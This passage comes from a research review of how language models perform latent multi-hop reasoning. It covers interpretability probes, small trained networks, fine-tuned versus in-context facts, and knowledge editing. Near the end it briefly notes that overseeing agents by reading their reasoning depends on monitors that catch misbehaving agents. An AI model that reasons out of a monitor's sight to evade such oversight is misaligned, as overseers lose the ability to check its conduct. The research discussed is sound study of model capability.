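| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.5 | 59.0 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 12.5 | 56.5 | 79.7 |

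Qwen3 235B had every fact a question needed almost as often as GPT-5 but answered less than half as many questions correctly, so missing facts can't explain most of the gap. Qwen also failed the forget test far more often. Open models didn't always do worse than closed ones on that test, since the open GLM-4.5 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.1, and the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly. GPT-OSS-120B's 100% is weak evidence because it had every fact for only 32 of the 200 questions.

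The paper concludes that current systems are good at following reasoning steps they are given but bad at working out the steps themselves. It doesn't test the first half of that claim directly, because the models never got the same questions with the steps named. The question selection provides some support, though. The researchers kept only questions that Qwen3 235B answered correctly when it had the relevant sentence for every hop, so for these questions at least, it could usually combine the facts once it had them. A reasoning version of that model scored 21.5% when it had to find the sentences itself.

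### Extra steps and missing ones

Reasoning models can also stray from the required steps when they are given all the documents. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) had people read the written reasoning of six models on questions from MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They counted a hop each time a model drew on a new document and compared the model's sequence of hops with the one the question required.

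The models' most common mistake was adding unnecessary hops. Irrelevant steps were more harmful early in the chain than after the model had finished the necessary ones. The models skipped necessary hops less often, but they rarely reached the right answer when they did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes answered correctly despite an incomplete chain on questions comparing two things.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning produced a fully correct chain for 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions. The 70-billion-parameter version was much steadier. But the four-hop figures probably rest on very few questions, since the paper's four-hop percentages for different models are 9, 45 and 73, which match 1, 5 and 8 out of 11.

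The models had particular trouble when the question left out the link between two facts. One such question asks for Dambar Shah's grandchild, but the documents say only that he was the father of Krishna Shah, who was the father of Rudra Shah. On questions of this type, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen got 10% right and misread 30%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter Llama got 50–55% right. When the question named the link, for example by asking whether the directors of two films came from the same country, all six models followed the right chain at least 94% of the time. These easier questions came mainly from 2WikiMultiHopQA, while many of the harder ones came from MuSiQue, whose documents are more confusing. The unstated link may therefore account for only part of the difference.

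## What happens inside the network between two lookups

When a model knows both facts and still gives the wrong answer, something goes wrong between the first lookup and the second. Researchers investigate by reading and altering the network's internal numbers while it processes a question. This requires the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-6 Astra, so the evidence comes from open models with up to 70 billion parameters and from small networks that researchers trained themselves.

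### The standard account

Each layer of a language model consists of attention, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, which works on one token at a time and seems to store most of the model's factual knowledge. A token's state is the list of numbers that represents it after a given layer.

In the standard account, a model completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" in three steps:

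1. In the early layers, the state at "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon, the bridge entity.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last word, "is", where the model will produce its answer.
3. In the later layers, the model looks up Lennon's spouse, and the state at "is" comes to represent Yoko Ono.

The logit lens is one way to look for these steps. A model normally converts only the state from its last layer into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. If "John" gets a high probability at "Imagine", the state probably contains information about Lennon.

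Before the SOCRATES test, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*. In one of their 45,595 prompts, the model has to name Stevie Wonder's mother, but the prompt identifies him only as the singer of "Superstition". They checked whether his name got a higher probability with that song in the prompt than with another, such as "Thriller". In each model's best layer, the correct song raised the singer's probability, or the equivalent happened for other prompts, in 71%, 72% and 78% of cases, from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

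Yang and colleagues studied the second hop with activation patching, which replaces a state partway through a forward pass to see how the output changes. They adjusted the state to represent Stevie Wonder more strongly. If the model uses the bridge, its prediction should move closer to the one it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases, so the second hop, unlike the first, did not become stronger with model size. They suggest that this could explain why the compositionality gap did not shrink in larger GPT-3 models.

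The result is now mainly of historical interest, because recent frontier models combine remembered facts far more often. Its measure of the second hop is also limited, since it counts how often the prediction moves in the right direction but not how far it moves or whether the final answer is correct.

### Finding the bridge earlier

The logit lens can miss a bridge in the early layers, where a state may contain the information in a form that the output conversion can't decode. Patchscopes avoids this problem by making the model describe the state in words. Researchers copy the state into a placeholder at the end of a second prompt, after short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. If the state represents Lennon, the model should then describe him.

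Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes on six open models. For 46–75% of the questions that a model answered correctly, they could decode the bridge at the end of its description ("Imagine" in the example). The table shows the average layer at which the bridge and the answer first appeared for those questions. The last column gives the share of incorrectly answered questions that they could get the model to answer correctly, using a method explained below.

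| Model | Layers | Bridge appears | Answer appears | Failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 41–42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 32–36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 39–47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 57–58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 56–66% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 62–63% |

In all six models, the bridge appeared before the answer on average. The evidence for the middle step is less clear. Using three methods, Biran and colleagues detected important information passing to the last word in 78–97% of correct answers. One of the methods was attention knockout, which stops one token from drawing on another in chosen layers.

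However, they could decode the bridge at the last word in only 34–75% of correct answers. In three of the six models, the bridge first appeared there later, on average, than the answer did. In Llama 3 70B, for example, the answer first appeared at layer 30.7 on average and the bridge at 35.2. These averages cover different sets of questions, but they raise the possibility that the model doesn't always carry the bridge's identity to the last word before finding the answer.

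### Arriving too late

Biran and colleagues propose that many failures happen because the model identifies the bridge too late, when the remaining layers may not contain the second fact. Their results for Llama 3 8B fit this explanation well. The bridge appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. Important information also began moving to the last word earlier in the failures, at layer 7.5 compared with 10.2 for correct answers. The model may therefore have been passing information on before it had identified Lennon.

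The other models fit less well. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures. The comparison of when information moves is also uneven. For correct answers, a layer counted only if blocking attention there made the answer wrong, but for failures any change in the output counted, which is easier to cause.

A more direct test is back-patching, which copies a token's state from a later layer to an earlier one and reruns the rest of the forward pass. This gives the model another chance to use the earlier layers. It corrected the answers to 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token patched. In these cases, the network contained the knowledge it needed but had not used it at the right time.

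These rates overstate what a practical method could achieve. Biran and colleagues counted a question as rescued if any pair of layers produced the right answer, but someone using the method on a new question wouldn't know which pair to choose. Larger models also get more chances, since a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs and an 80-layer model has 3,160.

Besides lateness, another possible cause is an overly strong bridge. Pan and colleagues' survey describes work that traced some errors to this. The model represents Lennon so strongly in the later layers that his name outweighs Yoko Ono's.

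### The odds of finding facts in order

A forward pass goes through the layers only once, so the order of the layers that store the facts could matter. Balesni and colleagues describe a hypothetical two-hop case in which layer 20 stores the fact that Lennon performed "Imagine" and layer 10 stores the name of his spouse. By the time the model identifies Lennon, it has already passed the layer with his spouse's name.

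If each fact sat in one random layer, two facts would be in a usable order half the time. The same reasoning extends to longer chains. There are $k!$ possible orders for $k$ facts, and only one of them works:

$$P(\text{usable order}) = \frac{1}{k!}$$

This gives 1/2, 1/6 and 1/24 for two, three and four hops. The chances in a 32-layer model would be slightly lower, about 48%, 15% and 3%, because two facts could fall in the same layer.

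Balesni and colleagues treat 50% as a lower bound on two-hop accuracy if layer order were the only problem, because a model may store a fact more than once. With two copies of each fact in random layers, a two-hop chain fails only if both copies of the second fact come before both copies of the first. That happens in one of six possible orders, so accuracy would be about 83%.

The table compares these predictions with two models' scores in Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, all in percent.

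| Hops | One copy of each fact | Two copies of each fact | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 83 | 31 | 60 |
| 3 | 17 | 52 | 7 | 34 |
| 4 | 4 | 25 | Near chance | Near chance |

Opus 4 scores below even the one-copy prediction, so layer order can't be its only problem. Gemini 3 Pro scores between the two predictions at two and three hops. At four hops, the one-copy prediction is 4%, which would be hard to distinguish from guessing.

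When Detkov and colleagues tested open models on remembered facts, the models scored 37–64% at two hops and at most 12% at four. These scores are roughly what we would expect if the models stored only one copy of each fact, but many other explanations also predict a steep fall. Nobody has shown that the models failed specifically on the chains whose facts were stored in the wrong order.

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* estimated how much information networks had stored. The results provide some evidence that a network must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without writing out the steps, but only once if it can write them out.

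The argument also leaves out the possibility that a fact is spread over several neighbouring layers, and that training is unlikely to place facts at random. Moving the bridge to the last word may also take several layers, so two facts in the right order could still be too close together. Even the right order doesn't guarantee success, since models still failed when Balesni and colleagues forced newly trained facts into that order.

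### Answers that appear before the bridge

The argument also assumes that a model must identify the bridge before it can find the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B, using questions of up to four hops that each model answered correctly and whose individual facts it also knew.

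In Llama 3 8B, when both the first bridge and the answer could be decoded, the answer appeared at an earlier layer than the bridge in 37% of two-hop cases, 46% of three-hop cases and 70% of four-hop cases. The paper's main text describes two-hop questions as showing no inversion, which is true of the average layers but not of the individual cases in that 37%.

The averages support the challenge less than the individual cases do. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge at layer 5.6. In the other five combinations of model and chain length, the bridge came first on average in the unfiltered results.

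Some of the early answers may match only by chance. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes can produce common countries and cities when it decodes early layers. After they filtered out descriptions that had little to do with the question, the answer still came first for Llama 3 8B on four-hop questions, but by less than one layer.

Their explanation is that the early layers bring up many related facts at once, including possible answers, and attention in later layers selects among them. The model might bring up an answer from the last words of a question before it has worked out the bridge. To test whether these early answers affect the output, they disrupted individual states and measured how much the correct answer's probability fell.

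In GPT-J, disrupting early layers at the last few words had a larger effect than disrupting them at the name the question starts from. In Llama 3 8B, the last words mattered much less than that name, so the answer may be readable early in the model without having much influence on its output.

Shortcuts are another possible reason for early answers. A model that knows each individual fact may also have memorized a direct link between the first entity and the answer. According to Pan and colleagues, researchers who used Patchscopes to distinguish shortcuts from combining facts found a bridge only when models combined facts.

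### A network that knows a fact but can't use it second

Training a small network from scratch removes much of this uncertainty, because researchers control which facts and combinations it is trained on. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-layer network on 40,000 invented facts that link 2,000 entities through 200 relations. The training data included every fact on its own, as well as 273,600 two-hop questions that used only 95% of the facts.

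The researchers then tested it on new combinations. In the table, "practised" facts appeared in the two-hop training questions and "isolated" facts did not. Scores are in percent, and the last column shows scores after a repair described below.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Network with shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100 | 100 |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80 | 97 |
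| Practised | Isolated | Near 0 | 97 |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near 0 | 84 |

The standard network could use an isolated fact for the first lookup but not for the second, even after 3.5 million training steps. It had learned these facts, since it answered direct questions about them correctly.

The logit lens showed that the network had formed the bridge by layer 5, after which the probability of the final answer began to rise. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the bridge's state with one from another fact that led to the same entity. Late in training, the network usually still gave the right answer, so it had learned to represent an entity in much the same way whichever fact led to it. This explains why an isolated fact could supply the bridge.

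The problem was in the upper layers. When the network answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers can find the answer, and the upper layers only need to turn it into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to use the bridge to look up another fact. They had been trained to do this only for facts that appeared second in two-hop questions.

Two tests support this explanation. For single facts, a simple linear formula predicted the final state almost perfectly from the state at layer 5, which suggests that little computation remained after that layer. The formula was much less accurate for two-hop questions. In the second test, blocking attention in layers 6 to 8 barely affected answers about single facts but reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero.

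Zhang and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, they gave layers 6 to 8 extra training on the isolated facts, using the network's internal states as input instead of tokens. This training included no two-hop questions with isolated facts, yet accuracy on both failing groups rose substantially. It took less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original training.

The second repair made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four. The result is a simple looped transformer, which passes its states through the same layers twice. The upper half can then look up anything the lower half learns to look up.

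Sharing layers also changed how the network represented the bridge. In the standard network, the bridge's state at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about 0 with the layer 1 state produced when a prompt named that entity. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. With shared layers it was 0.81, so the second pass could process the bridge much like a name in the prompt.

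The size of the improvement is uncertain because the shared network's scores are lower in an appendix than in the main results. It scores about 80% rather than 97% when only the first fact is isolated, and 60% rather than 84% when both are. The repair also worked on ordinary-language questions based on Wikidata facts, where a GPT-style network scored 79% when only the second fact was isolated and 66% when both were.

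These results suggest a different version of the layer-order problem, in which the network learns to look up isolated facts in its lower half rather than in random layers. Lookups there work for the first hop but not the second, so the network should fail almost every time it has to combine two isolated facts. If the facts were in random layers, it would fail half the time.

Early in training, while Zhang and colleagues' network was still memorising its two-hop questions, the answer became visible before the bridge had clearly formed. Some of the early answers that Liu and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B could likewise come from memory of the whole combination.

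Venuto and Venuto traced the failure in another 8-layer network to a similar cause, but fixed it without changing the layers. They put a placeholder before single facts so that each fact appeared where the second hop of a question would be. When they did this for both practised and isolated facts, the network learned to use the isolated ones in two-hop questions. Doing it for the isolated facts alone did not work. The network seems to need practised facts in the new format to connect that format with the two-hop questions it can already answer.

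### Why the prompt may make joining easier

A fact in the prompt avoids some of these problems. The model can retrieve a remembered fact only in the layers that have learned to do so, but the words of the prompt remain available at every layer. Attention can therefore read the fact after the model has identified the bridge, whether that happens in layer 10 or layer 20.

This fits Detkov and colleagues' finding that models combine facts from the prompt far more reliably than remembered ones. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) also cites earlier studies in which models failed to combine remembered facts but could combine facts in the prompt. These results cover only the models' answers and don't show which layers the models used.

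The three-layer network that Guo and colleagues trained gives more direct evidence about the mechanism. It finds the bridge in its second layer and the answer in its third. Each prompt contained five two-hop chains with newly shuffled labels, so the network couldn't memorise the facts. Skipping all the MLPs barely reduced its accuracy, which shows that attention alone was enough for both lookups.

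For roughly the first 400 training steps, the network guessed among the ends of the five chains. It treated only the ends as likely answers because each bridge appears twice in the prompt, as the result of the first fact and as the start of the second, and the two appearances cancelled each other out in the network's calculation. After about 800 steps, it abruptly began to follow the correct chain.

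Guo and colleagues' network had only three layers and always did each lookup in a fixed layer, so their experiment doesn't show that attention can retrieve the same fact at many different layers. The network also had no lasting facts to store, so the task required little of its MLPs. The idea that large models benefit from being able to attend to the prompt at many depths is therefore still an inference. Blocking attention to the second fact in different groups of layers could test whether other layers can retrieve it instead. Even if the inference is right, a long chain in the prompt could use up the available layers.

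Mixed-source questions should avoid part of the problem with remembered facts, because at least one lookup can use the prompt. If the prompt states that Mara's sister works at the Prado, the model can start retrieving facts about the museum as soon as it processes the name, before it reaches the question. Attention may then retrieve both the Prado and its city from the same position. If the remembered fact comes first, such as that a whale is a mammal, later layers can retrieve the fact about mammals from the prompt. In either order, the model may not need a second memory lookup in its upper layers, the step that Zhang and colleagues' network could not perform with isolated facts.

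## New facts placed in the prompt compared with new facts trained into the weights

Researchers can't control what a model learned in pretraining, but they can invent facts and either put them in the prompt or train them into the weights. If a model reasons well with an invented fact in its prompt but badly with the same fact in its weights, the difference can't be due to the model having already memorised the answer. The comparison also matters to developers, who can either state new information in every prompt or train the model on it.

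### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains that link a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. For example, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The researchers fine-tuned four models on questions about each individual fact, with 30 wordings of each. To help the models learn to join facts, they also included two-hop questions about 450 of the chains, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written steps. They then tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243 chains.

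Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts. They did well on the test questions when they wrote out the steps, but scored at chance when they didn't. Without written steps, Llama and Qwen showed no preference for the right city at any stage of training.

GPT-4o was a frontier model in 2024, yet it failed as completely as the two small open models. It also did worse than GPT-4o mini when the models wrote out their steps, which Balesni and colleagues think may be due to how OpenAI's fine-tuning service teaches it new facts. The GPT-4o result may therefore reflect the service as much as the model.

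### Two attempted repairs

Balesni and colleagues first tested whether Llama failed because it stored the facts in the wrong order across its layers. They trained only the lower layers on the first-hop facts and only the middle layers on the second-hop facts, then trained the whole network on two-hop questions, but accuracy stayed at chance.

The other repair used an extra training signal to teach the model to represent the bridge entity, Hay, at layer 10 of 32, on the last word of the phrase describing it. In one version, the model's internal state there had to predict the word "Hay". In the other, it had to resemble the word's embedding, the list of numbers a model starts from when it reads that word. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for the test questions, so it had probably memorised which bridge went with which question.

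These failures are evidence against two simple explanations: that the facts were in the wrong layers, and that the model only needed more encouragement to work out the bridge. The second test is less conclusive because the model never represented the right bridges in the test questions, so it doesn't show whether a model that did could complete the second hop.

Balesni and colleagues suspect a mismatch between two forms of the bridge. "Hay" is an output when the model learns whom Russ married, but an input when it learns where Hay was born. Training on single facts doesn't require the two forms to match, but to answer a two-hop question without writing out the intermediate step, the model has to use the output of one lookup as the input to the next. Writing "Hay" down solves the problem because the name then becomes ordinary input text for the second lookup.

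*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) supports this explanation with small synthetic tasks. Networks that had failed to join facts succeeded after training that added examples mapping each bridge entity to itself. The paper suggests that pretraining has a similar effect on large models, because they learn to copy and restate text. If so, a name first introduced in fine-tuning may lack a connection that "Madrid" already has.

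### Both facts in one document or one prompt

When Balesni and colleagues put both facts about each couple in the same training document, Llama 3 8B's accuracy without writing out its reasoning rose above zero, even if another sentence about the couple separated the two facts. Accuracy fell when the document also described three other couples, and returned to chance when it described ten others.

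This may not be two-hop reasoning. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that training can link Russ and Showing directly if they always appear in the same document. Even with three other couples in the document, a model that remembered only which cities appeared in it could guess the right one 25% of the time.

Llama also scored above zero without fine-tuning when the prompt listed the facts, mixed with facts about ten other couples. Training can't have linked Russ to Showing here, though choosing a city at random from the prompt would be right 9% of the time. The Wikidata test by Detkov and colleagues gives stronger evidence that open models can join facts in a prompt. However, Guo and colleagues found that small ones can fail when the prompt contains a single decoy.

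### The same documents as context and as training data

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a closed model from 2024, the same material either as context or as fine-tuning data. They scored it by which of several possible answers it gave the highest probability, so it could not write out its reasoning.

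One set contained 69 short arguments about invented things, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model had to judge how troff and yomp are related. It scored somewhat above chance after fine-tuning on the arguments, and much higher when they were in the prompt. Both premises were always in the same training example, so even facts trained together were harder to use from the weights than from the prompt.

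A larger dataset copied the structure of real knowledge about animals and objects but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. With the real words, a model might read in separate places that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, then have to conclude that dogs are warm-blooded. Putting the facts in the prompt again worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. It hardly helped when the training material gave only a category's parent category and the model had to infer everything else about the category. Splitting the articles into single sentences made ordinary fine-tuning worse, which is consistent with Balesni and colleagues' finding that keeping related facts together helps.

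Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by putting the training documents in a prompt, having a language model write down what followed from them, and adding these conclusions to the training data. The fine-tuned model then often did better than the model with the documents in its prompt. However, this moves the reasoning to before fine-tuning. Once the training data includes the fact that dogs are warm-blooded, the model can answer the question with one lookup instead of two.

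The experiments used mainly one model, and the nonsense words may have made the prompts harder for it to use. In a preliminary test, replacing the names in another set with nonsense words lowered scores when the facts were in the prompt. Because the words were invented, the model also had no relevant facts from pretraining. The experiments therefore compare two facts in the prompt with two facts trained into the weights, and don't test questions that need one of each.

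### One new fact and one known fact

Balesni and colleagues got a different result when they taught Llama 3 8B only the first fact and relied on pretraining for the second. One invented fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The model had already learned from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala, so they could ask it who created her favourite language. They used 17 sets of about 20 invented facts, including some about countries of birth.

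The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, which supplied the second fact in each two-hop question. It answered roughly 20% of these questions without written steps, or about three in ten of those for which it knew both facts. No training text mentioned Nadia alongside Odersky, so the model must have joined two facts at least some of the time. Results varied widely with the kind of entity.

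Balesni and colleagues ran this test only on Llama, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have done better. Shi (2026) repeated it in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* and got similar results for ordinary fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B answered 17% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5 7B answered 11%. When the question named the real entity, they scored 67% and 66%.

In both studies, the invented fact came first and the real one second. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, tested both orders on OLMo 7B, an open model:

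- **New fact first:** The model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo, then had to say what language people speak in his city.
- **New fact second:** It learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, then had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

Fine-tuning helped in both orders. However, the experiments measured how highly the model ranked the right answer among the possible ones, and ranking it highly is easier than giving it. The effect also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

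When Feng and colleagues trained only the early layers on a new fact, the model could use it in the first step of a two-hop question but not in the second. Training only the late layers had the opposite effect. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both early and late layers, so it can store copies of a fact for use in either step.

This result is more encouraging than the one from Zhang and colleagues, whose small network could almost never use an isolated fact in the second position. OLMo had already been trained on a great deal of text before it was trained on the facts about John Doe, and it may have learned from that text how to use facts in either position. The more lenient scoring could also explain some of the difference.

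Feng and colleagues tested how models might learn this from text by further training OLMo and three other open models, each with roughly 8 billion parameters. The models could draw conclusions from new facts only if they had earlier learned other facts and then seen what followed from them. When the conclusions came before the facts, the ability didn't develop. A model seems to learn how to use a fact by reading conclusions that depend on facts it already knows.

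### Editing a fact and asking for its consequences

Knowledge editing tries to change a particular fact in a model's weights while leaving the rest alone. Earlier tests mainly checked whether the model gave the new fact when asked. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also tests whether the model changes its answers to questions that depend on that fact. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the model should also change its answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?"

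Their main set has questions of two to four hops, with one to four false facts edited into each chain. The table shows results in percent for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. MEND, ROME and MEMIT are editing methods that calculate specific changes to the weights. MeLLo leaves the weights unchanged and supplies the edited facts as text.

| Method | Edits recalled | Multi-hop, answer only | Multi-hop, written reasoning |
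|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| MeLLo | – | – | 38.9 |

Zhong and colleagues chose chains whose single facts GPT-J already knew. Before editing, its compositionality gap, the share of questions it got wrong despite knowing every fact, was about 60%. After editing with MEMIT, it knew every fact for 91.3% of the questions but answered only 7.0% of all the questions correctly, a gap of at least 92%.

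Written reasoning helped much less here than in the tests by Balesni and colleagues. The editing methods used one sentence per fact, while Balesni and colleagues used 30 wordings. An edited model may therefore recall a fact when asked in the expected way but fail to recall it during its own reasoning.

MeLLo has the model break the question into smaller ones and answer each from memory. A search system then finds the stored edit closest to each smaller question, and the model changes its answer if the edit contradicts it. Edited facts come from the retrieved text and the others from memory, so many of these questions draw on both. With MeLLo, GPT-J did almost as well after the edits as it had with written reasoning before them.

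The advantage shrank when the system had to choose among more edits. With the edits for 3,000 questions stored at once, GPT-J's score fell from 38.9% to 14.2%, and the score of GPT-3.5, a more capable closed model, fell from 52.1% to 30.9%. A second set was built from real changes between 2021 and 2023. With the edits for all 1,868 of its questions stored, GPT-3.5 fell from 91.1% to 85.5%, while GPT-J fell from 85.9% to 30.7%. The stronger model made better use of the supplied facts, but these scores depend on written steps and a search system, so they provide little evidence about implicit reasoning.

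### Learning to say a fact and learning to use it

Some MQuAKE questions end at the edited fact while others require a further step from it, an important difference that an average score hides. Suppose an edit moves the Prado to Lisbon. The model could say which city has the museum that owns *Las Meninas* without joining any facts, because the answer is "Lisbon", the word it has just learned to produce. To name the river in the Prado's city, it must connect Lisbon to the Tagus, which was not part of the edit.

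Shi separated two-hop questions whose answer was the newly trained word from those that used the edited fact as the first hop. In the test for Qwen2.5 7B, the newly trained word was the answer to 241 of 300 two-hop questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, three small models answered 81–89% of such questions correctly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 213 questions that used the edited fact as the first hop.

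| Source of the first fact | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (original chain) | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| CaKE | 27 | 34 | 31 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 |

CaKE adds practice questions that require the new fact, written by another language model, but they made little difference. Shi's method, LEGIBLE, is based on the idea that fine-tuning teaches a model to output a new fact without changing how it represents the bridge entity.

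Shi tested this by comparing the model's state at the end of a phrase such as "the country she is a citizen of" with its state at the country's name in a neutral sentence. If an edit has changed her country to Japan, the state for the phrase should be similar to the state for "Japan". Fine-tuning taught Qwen2.5 7B to output the new entity, but in a late layer the phrase's state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of the questions, up from 23% before fine-tuning.

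Replacing the state at that phrase with the one for the new entity raised the accuracy of the less successful fine-tuning methods on Qwen2.5 7B from 21–28% to 54–55%, so the model could often complete the second hop if it had the right bridge. LEGIBLE builds this into training by rewarding the model for representing the phrase the way it represents the entity's name, without using any multi-hop questions.

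LEGIBLE also did well on Balesni and colleagues' mixed test, scoring 49% with Llama 3 8B and 41% with Qwen2.5 7B. Their two methods of training the bridge scored at most 22%. Those methods also tried to make the model represent the right entity, but they used as targets the word the model should say and the form in which that word enters the network. Shi's results suggest that the second hop needs a form that the model builds only after reading the name.

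The scoring inflates every method's score. A reply counts as correct if it contains the right name, even if it also gives the bridge or the old answer, and each model gets two chances with different wordings. Under a stricter rule, LEGIBLE's score on Qwen2.5 7B falls to 50% and the score for facts from pretraining falls to 35%, but the order stays the same.

The method also relies on the model already having a good representation of the bridge. The model has one for Japan, but it has no prior information about Hay. LEGIBLE's success therefore doesn't show that the method would work for two invented facts.

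The position of the edited fact still matters a lot with AlphaEdit, a newer editing method that works on early layers. AlphaEdit scored 46–53% when the new fact came first, much better than ordinary fine-tuning, but only 2–12% when the model had to work out the subject of the edited fact before using it. This fits the finding by Feng and colleagues that early layers support the first hop but not the second.

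A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, had the same problem. With ordinary fine-tuning, it correctly answered 38% of the questions with a new first fact, compared with 61% for the original chains. LEGIBLE raised the 38% to 78%.

One of Shi's comparisons also suggests that a fact in the prompt works differently from a fact in the weights. Shi trained the model so that the bridge phrase's state matched the one it has when the prompt contains the new fact, but accuracy was only 25–32%, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. The model may not need to turn the later phrase into a representation of Japan if attention can return to the sentence that states the fact.

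### How well fine-tuned facts represent pretrained ones

Fine-tuned facts resemble pretrained ones in at least one important way. Balesni and colleagues cite studies in which models that learned "A is B" often couldn't answer the reverse question, whether they learned the fact in pretraining or fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues worded each fact in many ways so that their models would learn the facts rather than particular sentences. The models succeeded when they reasoned in writing, which suggests that this worked.

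Even so, their invented people are unlike most real entities. Each bridge entity appears in only two facts and at most one two-hop question, whereas Tokyo appears in thousands of contexts, sometimes as the answer and sometimes as the starting point. Whether a model can use a fact without writing out intermediate steps may depend on how often, and in what roles, the fact appeared during pretraining.

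Training may also stop before a model can use the facts it has memorised. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) describes a delay between memorising a fact and being able to use it. Balesni and colleagues trained models on their data on two invented facts for only one pass, although the data contained 30 wordings of each question. The models' predictions of the test answers had stopped improving, which makes a delay less likely but doesn't rule it out.

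*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) divides the facts a model already knows into "active" facts, which help it extend new training to related cases, and "inert" facts, which it can only recall. How easily a simple linear formula could read the facts from the model's internal states was a better predictor of which were active than how well the model recalled them.

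Balesni and colleagues therefore warn that tests with real facts can produce false successes, because the model may remember the whole answer, while tests with invented facts can produce false failures, because the training is so unlike pretraining. The test with Scala shows that models can sometimes combine separately learned facts without writing out the steps, although the first result alone would have suggested that they can't.

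Balesni and colleagues also tested 19 models on real two-hop questions from Biran and colleagues, counting only questions where the model knew both facts. The gap in accuracy between answers with and without written steps seemed to narrow in larger models, but without the steps many models still scored zero in most categories. Memorised answers could account for some of the improvement with size. The researchers recommend that anyone who hopes to oversee AI agents by reading their reasoning test directly whether a monitor catches agents that misbehave during realistic tasks.

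## Models trained from scratch: the effects of size and training data

Released models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too, as the four in Steele and Katz's password test did. Fine-tuning lets researchers control the new facts a model learns, but not its pretraining. Training from scratch lets them control both, so they can train several sizes on identical text or change only the text. However, the resulting networks are less realistic, since most have under 1 billion parameters and were trained on little except invented facts.

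### Joining facts long after memorising them

A network may need far more training to combine facts than to memorise them. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-layer network on 20 random facts about each of 2,000 invented entities, plus two-hop questions built from 95% of those facts. Zhang and colleagues later used a dataset of the same size to study the network's layers.

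After about 14,000 training steps, the network answered over 99% of its training questions correctly, but its accuracy on new combinations had never exceeded 9.2%. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered almost all the new combinations correctly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Wang, Yue and colleagues explain the delay by counting what the network has to store. Suppose it trains on $N$ single facts and on $\varphi$ two-hop questions for each of them. It can memorise every answer, or it can keep one copy of each fact in its lower layers for the first hop and another in its upper layers for the second:

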